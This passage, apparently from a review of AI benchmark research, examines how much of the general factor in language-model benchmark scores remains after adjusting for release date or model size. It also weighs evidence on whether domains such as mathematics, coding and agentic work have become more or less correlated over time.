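Cohort comparisons are weak because each cohort contains few models. Some researchers instead keep all the models in one score matrix and subtract the part of each score that release date or model size predicts. The factor that remains reflects differences between models of the same age or size. This method shows how much of the factor's high share of variance in pooled data comes from mixing old models with new ones, or small with large, but not whether the factor has grown stronger or weaker.

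### How the adjustment works

The analyst first regresses each benchmark's standardised scores on release date, which gives an expected score for every date. A model's residual is its actual score minus the expected one, so a model with a residual of 0.5 on GPQA Diamond did half a standard deviation better than expected for its date. The analyst then standardises the residuals and calculates correlations and factors from them in the usual way.

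IQ tests treat age similarly. Ten-year-olds outscore six-year-olds on almost every mental test, so an IQ score compares a child with others of the same age. Without this adjustment, a sample with a wide range of ages would have an inflated general factor.

A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that every pair of benchmarks correlates at r and that date accounts for a fraction q of the variance in each benchmark. Then

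adjusted correlation = (r − q) / (1 − q)

which reverses the earlier formula for how a shared trend raises correlations. For a battery of 12 benchmarks with r = 0.78:

| Variance in each benchmark that date accounts for (q) | Adjusted correlation | PC1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 75% |
| 40% | 0.63 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 78% | 0 | 8% |

PC1's share of the variance falls slowly at first as date accounts for more of each benchmark's variance. It is still two-thirds when date accounts for 40% of the variance in every benchmark, so a strong factor can remain after the adjustment even if date matters a great deal. According to Zhu, the share would collapse after adjustment if the general factor were only a time trend, with each benchmark's loading proportional to its slope against date, and would stay the same if the factor had nothing to do with date.

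Subtracting a fitted straight line removes only a linear trend. If progress sped up during the period, the oldest and newest models would tend to lie above the line and those in between below it. This would happen on most benchmarks at once, so the adjusted factor would still contain some shared progress. Zhu fitted straight lines and mentions an S-shaped trend as a check still to be done.

### How closely the leading factor follows size and date

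In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores for 77 base models on benchmarks such as MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. The first principal component (PC1) explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. PC1 was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, PC2 gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and PC3 mainly reflected programming.

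The models came from 21 families, each trained by one developer using the same method at different sizes. Within a family, a model's position on PC1 rose linearly with the logarithm of its training compute (R² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). The lines had different slopes and heights because some developers turned compute into performance more efficiently than others.

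Parameter count on its own is therefore a poor guide across families. Ruan and colleagues list three Meta models of almost the same size:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 0.18 trillion | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 79% | 52% |

Adjusting for parameter count would leave almost all of these differences in the residuals, where they would look like differences in general ability between models of equal size.

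*CogBattery* (2026), which gives language models tasks from human cognitive psychology, found a correlation of 0.80 between the first principal component (PC1) and the logarithm of parameter count across model families, and 0.84 among families with several models. PC1 captured only 39% of the variance, far less than on the big leaderboards, and parallel analysis kept two dimensions. Noise does not explain the low share, since all but one of the tasks had a reliability of at least 0.87.

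Squaring the correlations puts these studies on one scale. The figure for Burnell and colleagues, who analysed HELM, is for their comprehension factor.

| Study | Predictor | Variance in the leading factor that it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Training compute, within a family | over 90% |
| *CogBattery* | Parameter count | 64% |
| Burnell and colleagues | Parameter count | 49% |
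| Zhu | Release date | 48% |
| Kearns | Parameter count | 47% |

Size or date typically accounts for about half of the variance in the leading factor, so a substantial general factor could remain among models of the same size or date. How much removing size or date reduces the factor's share of the variance depends on how strong the factor was to begin with. In *CogBattery*, if size were related only to the first principal component, removing size would leave that component with about 19% of the remaining variance.

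### Removing model size

Kearns tested the effect of model size using 4,395 models from version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The models range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The battery is narrow because all 19 tests come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice reasoning puzzles. One test involves looking up facts in a table of penguins, and another involves detecting sarcasm.

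For each test, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the score from random guessing, β sets the model size at which scores start to rise, and α sets how steeply they rise. Size accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the test.

Kearns then correlated the residuals from these curves. The mean rank correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance. By the formula above, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 means that size accounts for about 31% of the variance in a typical test, which is near the middle of the range he measured. A moderately strong general factor therefore remains among models of equal size. Some of it probably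 reflects progress over time, because newer models tend to do better than older ones of the same size.

### The structured capabilities model

Kearns mainly proposes building model size into the factor model instead of subtracting its effect beforehand. His structured capabilities model extends ordinary factor analysis with an equation in which each ability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, plus a remainder. Larger models are therefore expected to have higher abilities, but a model can fall short of what its size predicts. He also converts the scores to log-odds after allowing for guessing, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 55%.

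With raw scores and no size term, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the common variance and the next for 16%. With both of these changed, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory, a proxy for model size, and that the same is true of the general factor Ilić and Gignac found.

His own results suggest a different cause. He also fitted a version with log-odds but no size term, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Converting the scores to log-odds split the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Adding size slightly worsened the absolute fit by the standard indices but improved the measures that weigh fit against complexity.

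The general factor may still be present despite the split, because the three factors can correlate with one another. All three also rise with model size, which accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance and would by itself produce correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 between them. The mean correlation of 0.48 between residuals is a better measure of what remains after removing size than the 41%.

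Kearns also tested whether his factors predict new tests better than the principal components that Ruan and colleagues used. He left out one of the 19 tests at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then fitted a line relating those abilities to scores on the omitted test, using only the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used the line to predict the scores of the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions on the log-odds scale.

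| Predictor | Average error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count only | 3.561 |

Both sets of abilities predicted scores far better than size alone did, so benchmark scores contain a lot of information about a model that its size does not. The difference between the two sets is much less certain. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tests, but a single test, on reasoning about sequences of events, accounted for 70% of the total difference. His significance test gave a p-value of 0.64. A paired test, which suits the design better, gives about 0.18 on his published errors.

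### Removing release date

Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adapted Kearns's method to use release dates instead. The 96 complete configurations come from a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, in which 421 configurations had scores on at least eight of 13 candidate benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and their thresholds in advance. According to file records, Zhu finished the plan 59 minutes before the snapshot but deposited it publicly only afterwards.

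The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance. Its eigenvalue of 9.53 was above the parallel-analysis threshold of 1.79, while the second eigenvalue of 0.91 was below its threshold of 1.57. Date explained about half of the variance in the first factor of Zhu's three-factor model. After Zhu regressed every benchmark on date, that factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, and parallel analysis still kept one factor.

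The fall of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 that Zhu had set as the threshold for a substantial date effect. That threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, in which a correction for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold.

The 0.1-point gap is unimportant next to the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the fall in the share runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with a fall twice as large as the estimate, no fall, or a rise. The general factor follows date closely, but how much the share changes after the adjustment is uncertain.

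### Why the share is so unstable

Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the statistic. The three factors had sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, and the 74.5% is the first factor's share of their total, 10.45. However, the second eigenvalue of the whole correlation matrix is only 0.91, so no independent direction of shared variance after the largest can be much bigger than that. The second factor, at 2.34, must therefore overlap with the first.

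This can happen because Zhu fitted the factors by maximum likelihood, which gives the most weight to benchmarks with the least unique variance. The first factor can therefore mainly reflect one or two such benchmarks and capture less shared variance than a single factor could. If the three-factor model reproduces the correlations closely, the factor that captures the most shared variance must account for at least 8.63 (10.45 − 2 × 0.91) and at most 9.53 of the 10.45 total, or 83% to 91%. The 74.5% figure therefore probably understates the strength of the general factor.

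Zhu's other versions of the analysis support this:

| Version | First factor's share of common variance | Fall after date adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations, ordinary correlations | 74.5% | 14.9 points |
| One row per base model (89 rows) | 90.2% | 24.1 points |
| Log-odds of accuracies | 91.8% | – |
| Ranks | 94.5% | – |

The log-odds and rank versions reduce the influence of extreme scores, such as those of the few models that do well on CritPt. Log-odds stretch small differences near zero, and ranks ignore the distances between scores. In Kearns, by contrast, converting to log-odds lowered the largest factor's share. The two studies used different tests, numbers of factors and corrections for guessing, so the transformation has no fixed effect on that share.

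The fall may be larger with one row per base model for two reasons. First, different settings of one model share a release date but not a score, so date cannot explain the differences between them, and dropping the weaker settings should strengthen the link between score and date. Second, the share starts higher, so it has further to fall. After the adjustment, the share with one row per base model is 66.1%, which is 6.5 points above the figure for all 96 configurations. The gap was 15.7 points before the adjustment. The adjusted share seems to depend less on the choice of rows than the size of the fall does.

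Zhu also adjusted for training compute, using the 58 models with a published figure. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variance by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests that later models are also larger, so the two predictors split their shared variance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a regression on both predictors removes everything that date alone would remove, and usually more. The share can still rise when compute is added if compute removes more variance from the smaller factors than from the first, or if the factors change direction again.

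PC1's share of total variance does not have these problems, but Zhu gives it only for the unadjusted scores. We can roughly estimate the adjusted share from the implied mean correlation of 0.775. If a linear trend in date accounts for 48% of the variance in the general factor, and date affects the benchmarks only through that factor, the trend accounts for about 37% of the variance in a typical benchmark. Removing it would lower the mean correlation to about 0.64 and PC1's share to about 67%. Krakauer's detrended share of 77% on five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of 0.71, which is fairly close to 0.64. The 75% share in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, appears to include the date trend.

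### What remains after date adjustment

A three-factor model divides the adjusted scores into agentic and professional work, academic knowledge, and physics and hard reasoning. The physics and reasoning factor correlates at 0.67 with the agentic factor and 0.72 with the knowledge factor. Because the scores no longer include the date trend, these correlations are good evidence that models released at about the same time still differ in overall ability.

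The three factors are less certain. None of the rules for choosing the number of factors selected three, and the physics factor is close to a single benchmark, CritPt, which has a loading of 0.99. The next highest loading is 0.49, for Humanity's Last Exam. Resampling gave a range of 0.10 to 0.78 for the loading of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench on the agentic factor. Zhu hypothesized that the four economic benchmarks would form their own factor. They do load mainly on the agentic factor, but Zhu reports the hypothesis as unsupported because parallel analysis kept only one factor.

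### Predicting held-out benchmarks

An eigenvalue test checks whether a second factor is larger than chance would produce. Zhu also tested whether extra factors help predict scores, by hiding one economic benchmark at a time, summarising the other eleven in different ways, and predicting the hidden scores for models not used in the fitting. The prediction test used the original scores without date adjustment.

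| Information used to predict | Variance explained in the hidden economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale only | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |
| First factor only | 11% |

The average of the other benchmarks predicts scores much better than date and scale do, which is another sign that the general factor reflects more than a model's release date. The 11% probably results from the rotation, so it is weak evidence against a general factor. The factor scores in this test leave out what each factor shares with the other two, so the first factor alone is a poor measure of overall ability.

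Using three factors instead of the average cut the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The scores are standardised, so unexplained variance fell from about 23% to 19%. The reduction in error was 0.038 with one row per base model, and it ranged from 0.021 with two factors to 0.059 with five. It was positive for three of the four economic benchmarks individually, while the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The average reduction was larger for the eight other benchmarks, at 0.048, so the extra structure is not specific to economic tasks.

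Parallel analysis did not detect this structure because, with 96 models and 12 benchmarks, it retains a second factor only if the second eigenvalue is at least 1.57. A real but small second dimension can easily fall below that, so a set of benchmarks with one retained factor can still contain several abilities that help with prediction.

The gain calls for caution because it depends on the type of prediction method, and the plan did not specify a method in advance. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights towards zero, gave the gain of 0.037, and another linear method gave 0.036. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods had larger errors overall, as might be expected with only 96 models.

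Some of the benchmarks are also very similar to each other. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the predictors. A simple average gives Terminal-Bench Hard a weight of one eleventh, but a three-factor model can give more weight to the benchmarks most like the hidden one, so some of its gain over the average may come from near-duplicates. Zhu has not run the stricter test of hiding all the economic benchmarks at once.

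### From an adjusted snapshot to a trend

Newer models have more training data, better algorithms and more training after the initial stage, which may make them better at everything. Adjusting for release date removes the effect of this progress too, so the drop in the share from 79% to about 67% does not mean that the difference was an error. The unadjusted share is the better guide to how well one score predicts another across models from different years, while the adjusted share is more useful to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

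Release date is also an imperfect measure of progress. Models released on the same day can differ in size, budget and reasoning effort, and the general factor still reflects those differences after adjusting for date.

Adjusted shares have the same limitation as other pooled shares for measuring change since 2020. Subtracting a date trend from the scores removes the average improvement, but not any change in how closely the benchmarks correlate. The adjusted mean correlations of 0.71 for Krakauer, about 0.64 for Zhu and 0.48 for Kearns do not form a trend, because the studies use different tests and models, and Kearns removed size instead of date.

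Zhu's data would allow a direct comparison of earlier and later models. The snapshot and code are public, and 409 configurations have scores on the nine benchmarks with the best coverage. Splitting them by release date would give two halves of about 200. If the configurations were independent, that would be enough to detect a fall in the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.78 to about 0.64. Many are the same model with different settings, so the real power would be lower, but still far greater than with Krakauer's cohorts of seven and eight.

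No paper from 2026 appears to have made this split. In Zhu's snapshot of 409 configurations, it would cover only a short, recent period. When Zhu grouped them by ability, the median release date was September 2025 for the 302 weaker configurations and March 2026 for the 107 stronger ones. Comparing early and late releases in this snapshot could show whether the factor changed as the newest models arrived, but not whether it changed between 2020 and 2024.

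## Correlations between domains such as mathematics, coding and agentic work

PC1's share of variance describes a whole battery of benchmarks, so it can stay the same while two domains become less correlated and two others become more correlated. Finding out whether mathematics and coding have become more or less closely related requires correlating benchmarks, or groups of benchmarks, from different domains. Most published correlations of this kind come from Epoch AI, and nearly all pool models from several years. They also cover agentic work, a newer domain in which a model uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task.

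### Agreement within and between categories

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks from its public database into four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and calculated the rank correlation between every pair. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in the summary but 15 in the methods, and one sentence swaps the two medians. Epoch AI's newsletter on the same analysis gives 15 benchmarks and the same medians as above, so those figures are very probably correct.

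Two tests of the same domain don't correlate perfectly, because each has its own noise and peculiarities. Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 corrects for this, as in Spearman's formula, but with the within-category correlation in place of the reliability. The result, 0.86, is a rough estimate of the correlation between the domains themselves. It may be a little too high, because "Other" is not really a domain, and its benchmarks lower the within-category median if they have little in common.

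Release dates have a larger effect. Epoch AI's warning that wide date ranges raise correlations applies to FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems) as well as to METR Time Horizons, and the formula for removing a date trend shows what this does to the relationship between domains. The table assumes that release date accounts for the same fraction of the variance in every benchmark:

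| Variance that date accounts for | Same category | Different categories | Estimated correlation between domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The 40% row is close to the estimate of 37% for a typical benchmark in Zhu's battery, and its value of 0.72 is close to the correlations of 0.67 and 0.72 that Zhu found between date-adjusted factors. The match may be partly coincidence because the benchmarks differ, but both sets of results suggest that the domains are clearly related but distinct. The table also shows that a longer release window alone would make domains seem more closely related.

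### A second component that separates Claude models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from late 2025, applies principal component analysis to a wider set of benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that mattered most, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

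The second component (PC2) was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. These benchmarks carry about 80% of the weight in PC2:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
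| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on PC2 is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected from its overall ability. The five highest-scoring models on PC2 were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The lowest five included both GPT-5 and the far less capable GPT-4o-mini, which is possible because PC2 is uncorrelated with PC1.

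PC2 is weak evidence that mathematics and coding are separate, because it mostly contrasts operating computers with interpreting images. Its mathematics side consists of one benchmark, with about 7% of the squared weight. The two coding benchmarks with large weights in PC1, SWE-bench Verified and Aider polyglot (code editing in several programming languages), are not among the main benchmarks in PC2.

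The results also depend on how Epoch AI prepared the scores. It kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For each model, it took the best score on each benchmark across reasoning settings. It then converted scores between 0 and 1 to log-odds and filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight.

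Epoch AI gives no results without these steps, so their effects can only be inferred. Dropping older benchmarks probably shortens the span of release dates, and requiring eight scores favours well-known models from large developers. Both would tend to lower PC1's share. Filling in missing scores probably raises it, because a value estimated from similar models mostly follows the general pattern. Filling may also have helped PC2 exceed the parallel analysis threshold, which is set using random data with no filled cells and so doesn't account for structure that filling creates. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are mostly other Claude models, the filled values would also exaggerate what those models have in common.

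The 50% share is low partly because the analysis covers many benchmarks. The post names 18 and the index behind it had 39. For any number in that range, a 50% share implies a mean correlation of 0.47 to 0.49, if Epoch AI standardised the scores. With five benchmarks, the same correlation would give a share of 58%, still far below Krakauer's 90%. The implied correlation is also well below the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across its 15 well-covered benchmarks. Two analyses from one organisation, on overlapping data, can therefore differ by about 0.25 because of the choice of benchmarks and the treatment of missing scores. To show that domains have moved together or apart, a study has to find a larger change than that or hold those choices fixed.

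### Indices for mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI also publishes one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who fitted an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The ECI correlates with its component benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each benchmark is an input to the index.

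When a single capability score is used to predict benchmark results, the errors can show a model's uneven strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

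Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* turns these errors into separate indices. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general fit and recalculates each model's capability using only its scores in one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. Only models with scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain get an index. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

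These indices cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than coding. The formula sets the log-odds of a score equal to α(C − D). Suppose general capability rises by one unit a year while the log-odds of mathematics scores rise by two. The general fit will give the mathematics benchmarks a slope (α) of about 2. When Epoch AI then estimates capability from mathematics scores alone, it in effect divides by that slope and again gets one unit a year. Epoch AI also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it does so separately for each domain, as its documentation suggests, those two models are 20 points apart on every index, however much each domain improved between them. The indices can still show sudden jumps and differences between families of models.

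Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reports that Claude models had higher software engineering indices than general indices in most generations, including recent ones. Their mathematics indices were lower than their general indices, but the gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point, closer than earlier models.

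The narrower gap is weak evidence that the domains are moving together, at least for this developer, because it rests on two models and sometimes on only a few mathematics benchmarks. It also doesn't mean that Claude's profile has become even. The general index averages over all of a model's benchmarks, so a surplus in software engineering without a deficit in mathematics implies a deficit elsewhere, and the GeoBench result suggests it is in vision.

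### Coding against graduate-level science

In a single-author preprint, Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores across 34 models that 10 developers released from mid-2024 to March 2026. The scores are public, and most come from the developers themselves. Amin fitted a line in which each extra point on SWE-bench goes with 0.51 more points on GPQA, and treats a model's distance from that line as its specialisation. Claude models averaged 6.9 points below the line, so relative to this trend they were stronger at coding than at science questions, while Google's models averaged 5.5 points above it.

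Amin published every score, so it is possible to divide the models by year of release and calculate the correlation within each year:

| Released | Models | Standard deviation, SWE-bench | Standard deviation, GPQA | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 0.02 | −0.75 to 0.76 |
| 2025 | 18 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 0.59 | 0.16 to 0.83 |
| January to March 2026 | 9 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 0.02 | −0.65 to 0.68 |
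| All | 34 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

About 82% of the covariance between the two benchmarks comes from differences between the yearly averages, because newer models are better at both. When each model's scores are measured relative to the averages for its year, the correlation across the 34 models falls from 0.72 to 0.35.

The rise and fall in the table is not evidence of a trend, because all three intervals overlap widely and single models can change a correlation a lot. Leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had an unusually low GPQA score, raises the 2026 correlation from 0.02 to 0.38. Adding the five models from April 2026 that Amin lists separately instead raises it to 0.36. The 2026 SWE-bench scores also had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, about the same as the sampling error of a single score on its 500 tasks. With so little real difference between models on SWE-bench,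 a correlation near zero would be unsurprising even if coding and science ability were closely related.

Amin similarly argues that the relationship was weak before 2025 because the early models covered too narrow a range on SWE-bench. But their range was not much narrower than the range from 2025 onwards (32 points against 39), and seven models are too few to measure a correlation.

The slopes within each developer's releases run from 0.23 GPQA points per SWE-bench point for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google. Amin reads this as a fivefold difference in how well developers convert coding gains into reasoning gains. However, Google's slope depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the earliest of its five models. Without it, the slope is 0.57, close to the slope for the whole panel. DeepSeek's slope is low, but the two scores still correlate at 0.93 across its four releases because both rose over time.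 Its SWE-bench score rose much faster, from 16.8% to 74.4%, while its GPQA score rose from 66.2% to 79.9%.

A model's setting can matter as much as its developer. GPT-5.4 appears twice in the panel, scoring 84.2% on GPQA at its standard setting and 92.0% at its highest. Both rows list 77.2% on SWE-bench, possibly because OpenAI had reported only one score. Duplicates like this weaken the correlation between domains for reasons unrelated to the models.

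Amin also correlated three benchmarks across the nine models that had scores on all of them. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which both test expert knowledge, correlated at 0.89, while SWE-bench correlated at 0.65 with each. Such a gap would be expected if agentic coding draws on somewhat different abilities from question answering, but with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.65 correlations runs from just below zero to 0.92.

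Amin predicts that the correlation between SWE-bench and GPQA will stay above 0.5 in any panel of more than 30 frontier models up to May 2027. A panel that large would probably include models released over a year or more, so the prediction could come true just because scores on both benchmarks rise over time, even if models released at the same time had nearly unrelated scores.

### Four abilities instead of one

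In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended its index from one ability per model to four. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, which set how much it depends on each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend most purely on them:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), VPCT |
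| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests |

Mathematics and science share an ability here, while software engineering is grouped with other agentic work. This roughly agrees with Zhu's factors, in which the agentic benchmarks were also separate from academic knowledge.

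The data alone do not determine the four abilities well. Only 6% of the score matrix is filled, or about six scores per row, and repeated runs of the model without further assumptions settled on two different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that groups of expert humans, whom they included as test-takers, are at least as good as less expert groups at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, though four of the runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. Runs with three abilities still split between two solutions.

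Four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one, by about 1,000 units of log predictive density with a standard error of 33. Adding the two assumptions accounted for only about 107 of those units. The improvement is real, but it doesn't measure how distinct the domains are for language models, because the data include human scores. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse. A single index can't fit both patterns, so some of the gain must come from separating people from models.

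Legacy question answering is also doubtful as a separate ability because evaluators last ran its eight purest benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%. The difference between these benchmarks and the others could therefore reflect when evaluators stopped using them as much as any skill, and an analyst could mistake it for evidence of a separate domain.

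The assumption about new releases also makes this model poorly suited to tracking domains over time. It nudges the abilities of successive models upwards together, so the assumption itself would produce some of the correlation between them, especially for models with few scores.

### Specialisation on LM Arena

The best evidence on change over time comes from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes produce an Elo rating for each model in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories that were available throughout.

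At each date, Raman and colleagues took every developer's highest-rated model and subtracted two averages from its ratings, one for the developer's overall strength and one for the category. The remainders show where a developer is unusually strong or weak. They then measured the overall size of each developer's remainders, which grew at first and later shrank, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the full set. By this measure, developers became more specialised and then less so.

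Some of the differences lasted, with 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category having a remainder with the same sign in every quarter. Anthropic's models, for example, were always weaker in English than their overall rating would suggest. Models from Google and Meta tended to be strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in both coding and mathematics, which suggests that strengths in coding and mathematics are correlated on this leaderboard.

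Raman and colleagues also compared developers' profiles and found an average similarity of −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling developers within each category. They take this as little evidence of a common profile. But the comparison could hardly have come out otherwise, because subtracting the category averages forces the average similarity to about −1 / (N − 1) for N developers, or −0.05 for 21. The same arithmetic produced Krakauer's negative residual correlations.

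The measure of specialisation does not have that problem, and a regression on 106 changes of flagship model suggests why it might shrink. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger before a release was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of 12 developers. Raman and colleagues estimate that noise in the ratings explains only a small part of this, 0.10 to 0.14 of the slope of 0.48. However, the regression also gives every combination of developer and category its own average, which tends to exaggerate how much developers catch up when each has only about nine releases.

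Less specialisation does not necessarily mean a higher correlation between domains. If G is the standard deviation of overall ability across models and S is that of the specialised part, the correlation between two categories is

r = G² / (G² + S²)

so it depends on whether S shrinks faster than G. Raman and colleagues found that the field has become much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th, 20th and 50th shrank by 53%, 61% and 66%. Suppose the correlation was 0.80 at the start. If G then fell by 60% and S by 30%, the correlation would drop to 0.57, even though every developer had become less specialised. Nobody has reported the correlations themselves, so it is uncertain which way they moved. The ratings reflect what users prefer, too, and the categories overlap, since a coding prompt can also be a long one and an English one.

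### Correlations by cohort

No study appears to have published the correlation between mathematics and coding benchmarks separately for successive cohorts of models. Krakauer came closest, calculating residual correlations on five benchmarks for Periods 2 and 3.

| Pair | March 2023 to March 2024 | April to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and HumanEval (mathematics and coding) | −0.24 | 0.14 |
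| GSM8K and HumanEval (arithmetic and coding) | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond (coding and science) | −0.48 | −0.54 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (arithmetic and science) | −0.74 | −0.77 |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond (mathematics and science) | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Removing PC1 fixes the average of these figures, so they show only how pairs compare with one another. Coding moved closer to competition mathematics and slightly away from school arithmetic. Both changes are far smaller than the standard error, which is 0.71 on Fisher's scale with seven models in each period. Apart from the drop in the figure for mathematics and science, the pattern was stable.

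Comparing studies doesn't show whether domains have become more closely correlated either. The factors that Burnell and colleagues found among models from 2020 to early 2023 correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, while Zhu's date-adjusted factors, mostly from models released in 2025 and 2026, correlated at about 0.7. But the two sets of factors describe different domains, and uneven instruction tuning had lowered the correlations between the earlier ones.

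The split by Desai and colleagues is stronger evidence for the period since 2024. If mathematics, coding and agentic work had separated sharply when reasoning models arrived, most of their correlation results would probably not have held in both cohorts. They could still have missed a modest separation.

An analyst could calculate the missing figures from Epoch AI's domain indices by correlating the mathematics and software engineering indices of all models released in one year, then repeating this for the next. The indices' scaling rules out comparisons of progress, but a correlation does not change when either variable is rescaled or shifted. Anthropic's persistent lead in software engineering would lower the correlation in each year, and a narrowing gap in mathematics would raise it in the later ones. The calculation could not go back to 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*,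 the general index excludes models released before 2023 because their scores are too sparse, and few coding or agentic benchmarks from that time could distinguish between the models that existed.

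## Why one factor dominates, and what each explanation predicts over time

Factor analysis summarises the correlations between benchmarks but cannot explain them. The correlations have at least four possible explanations: one underlying ability, many separate abilities that developers improve together, knowledge from shared training text, and benchmarks that require overlapping skills. More than one could be true, and they predict different things for later cohorts of models.

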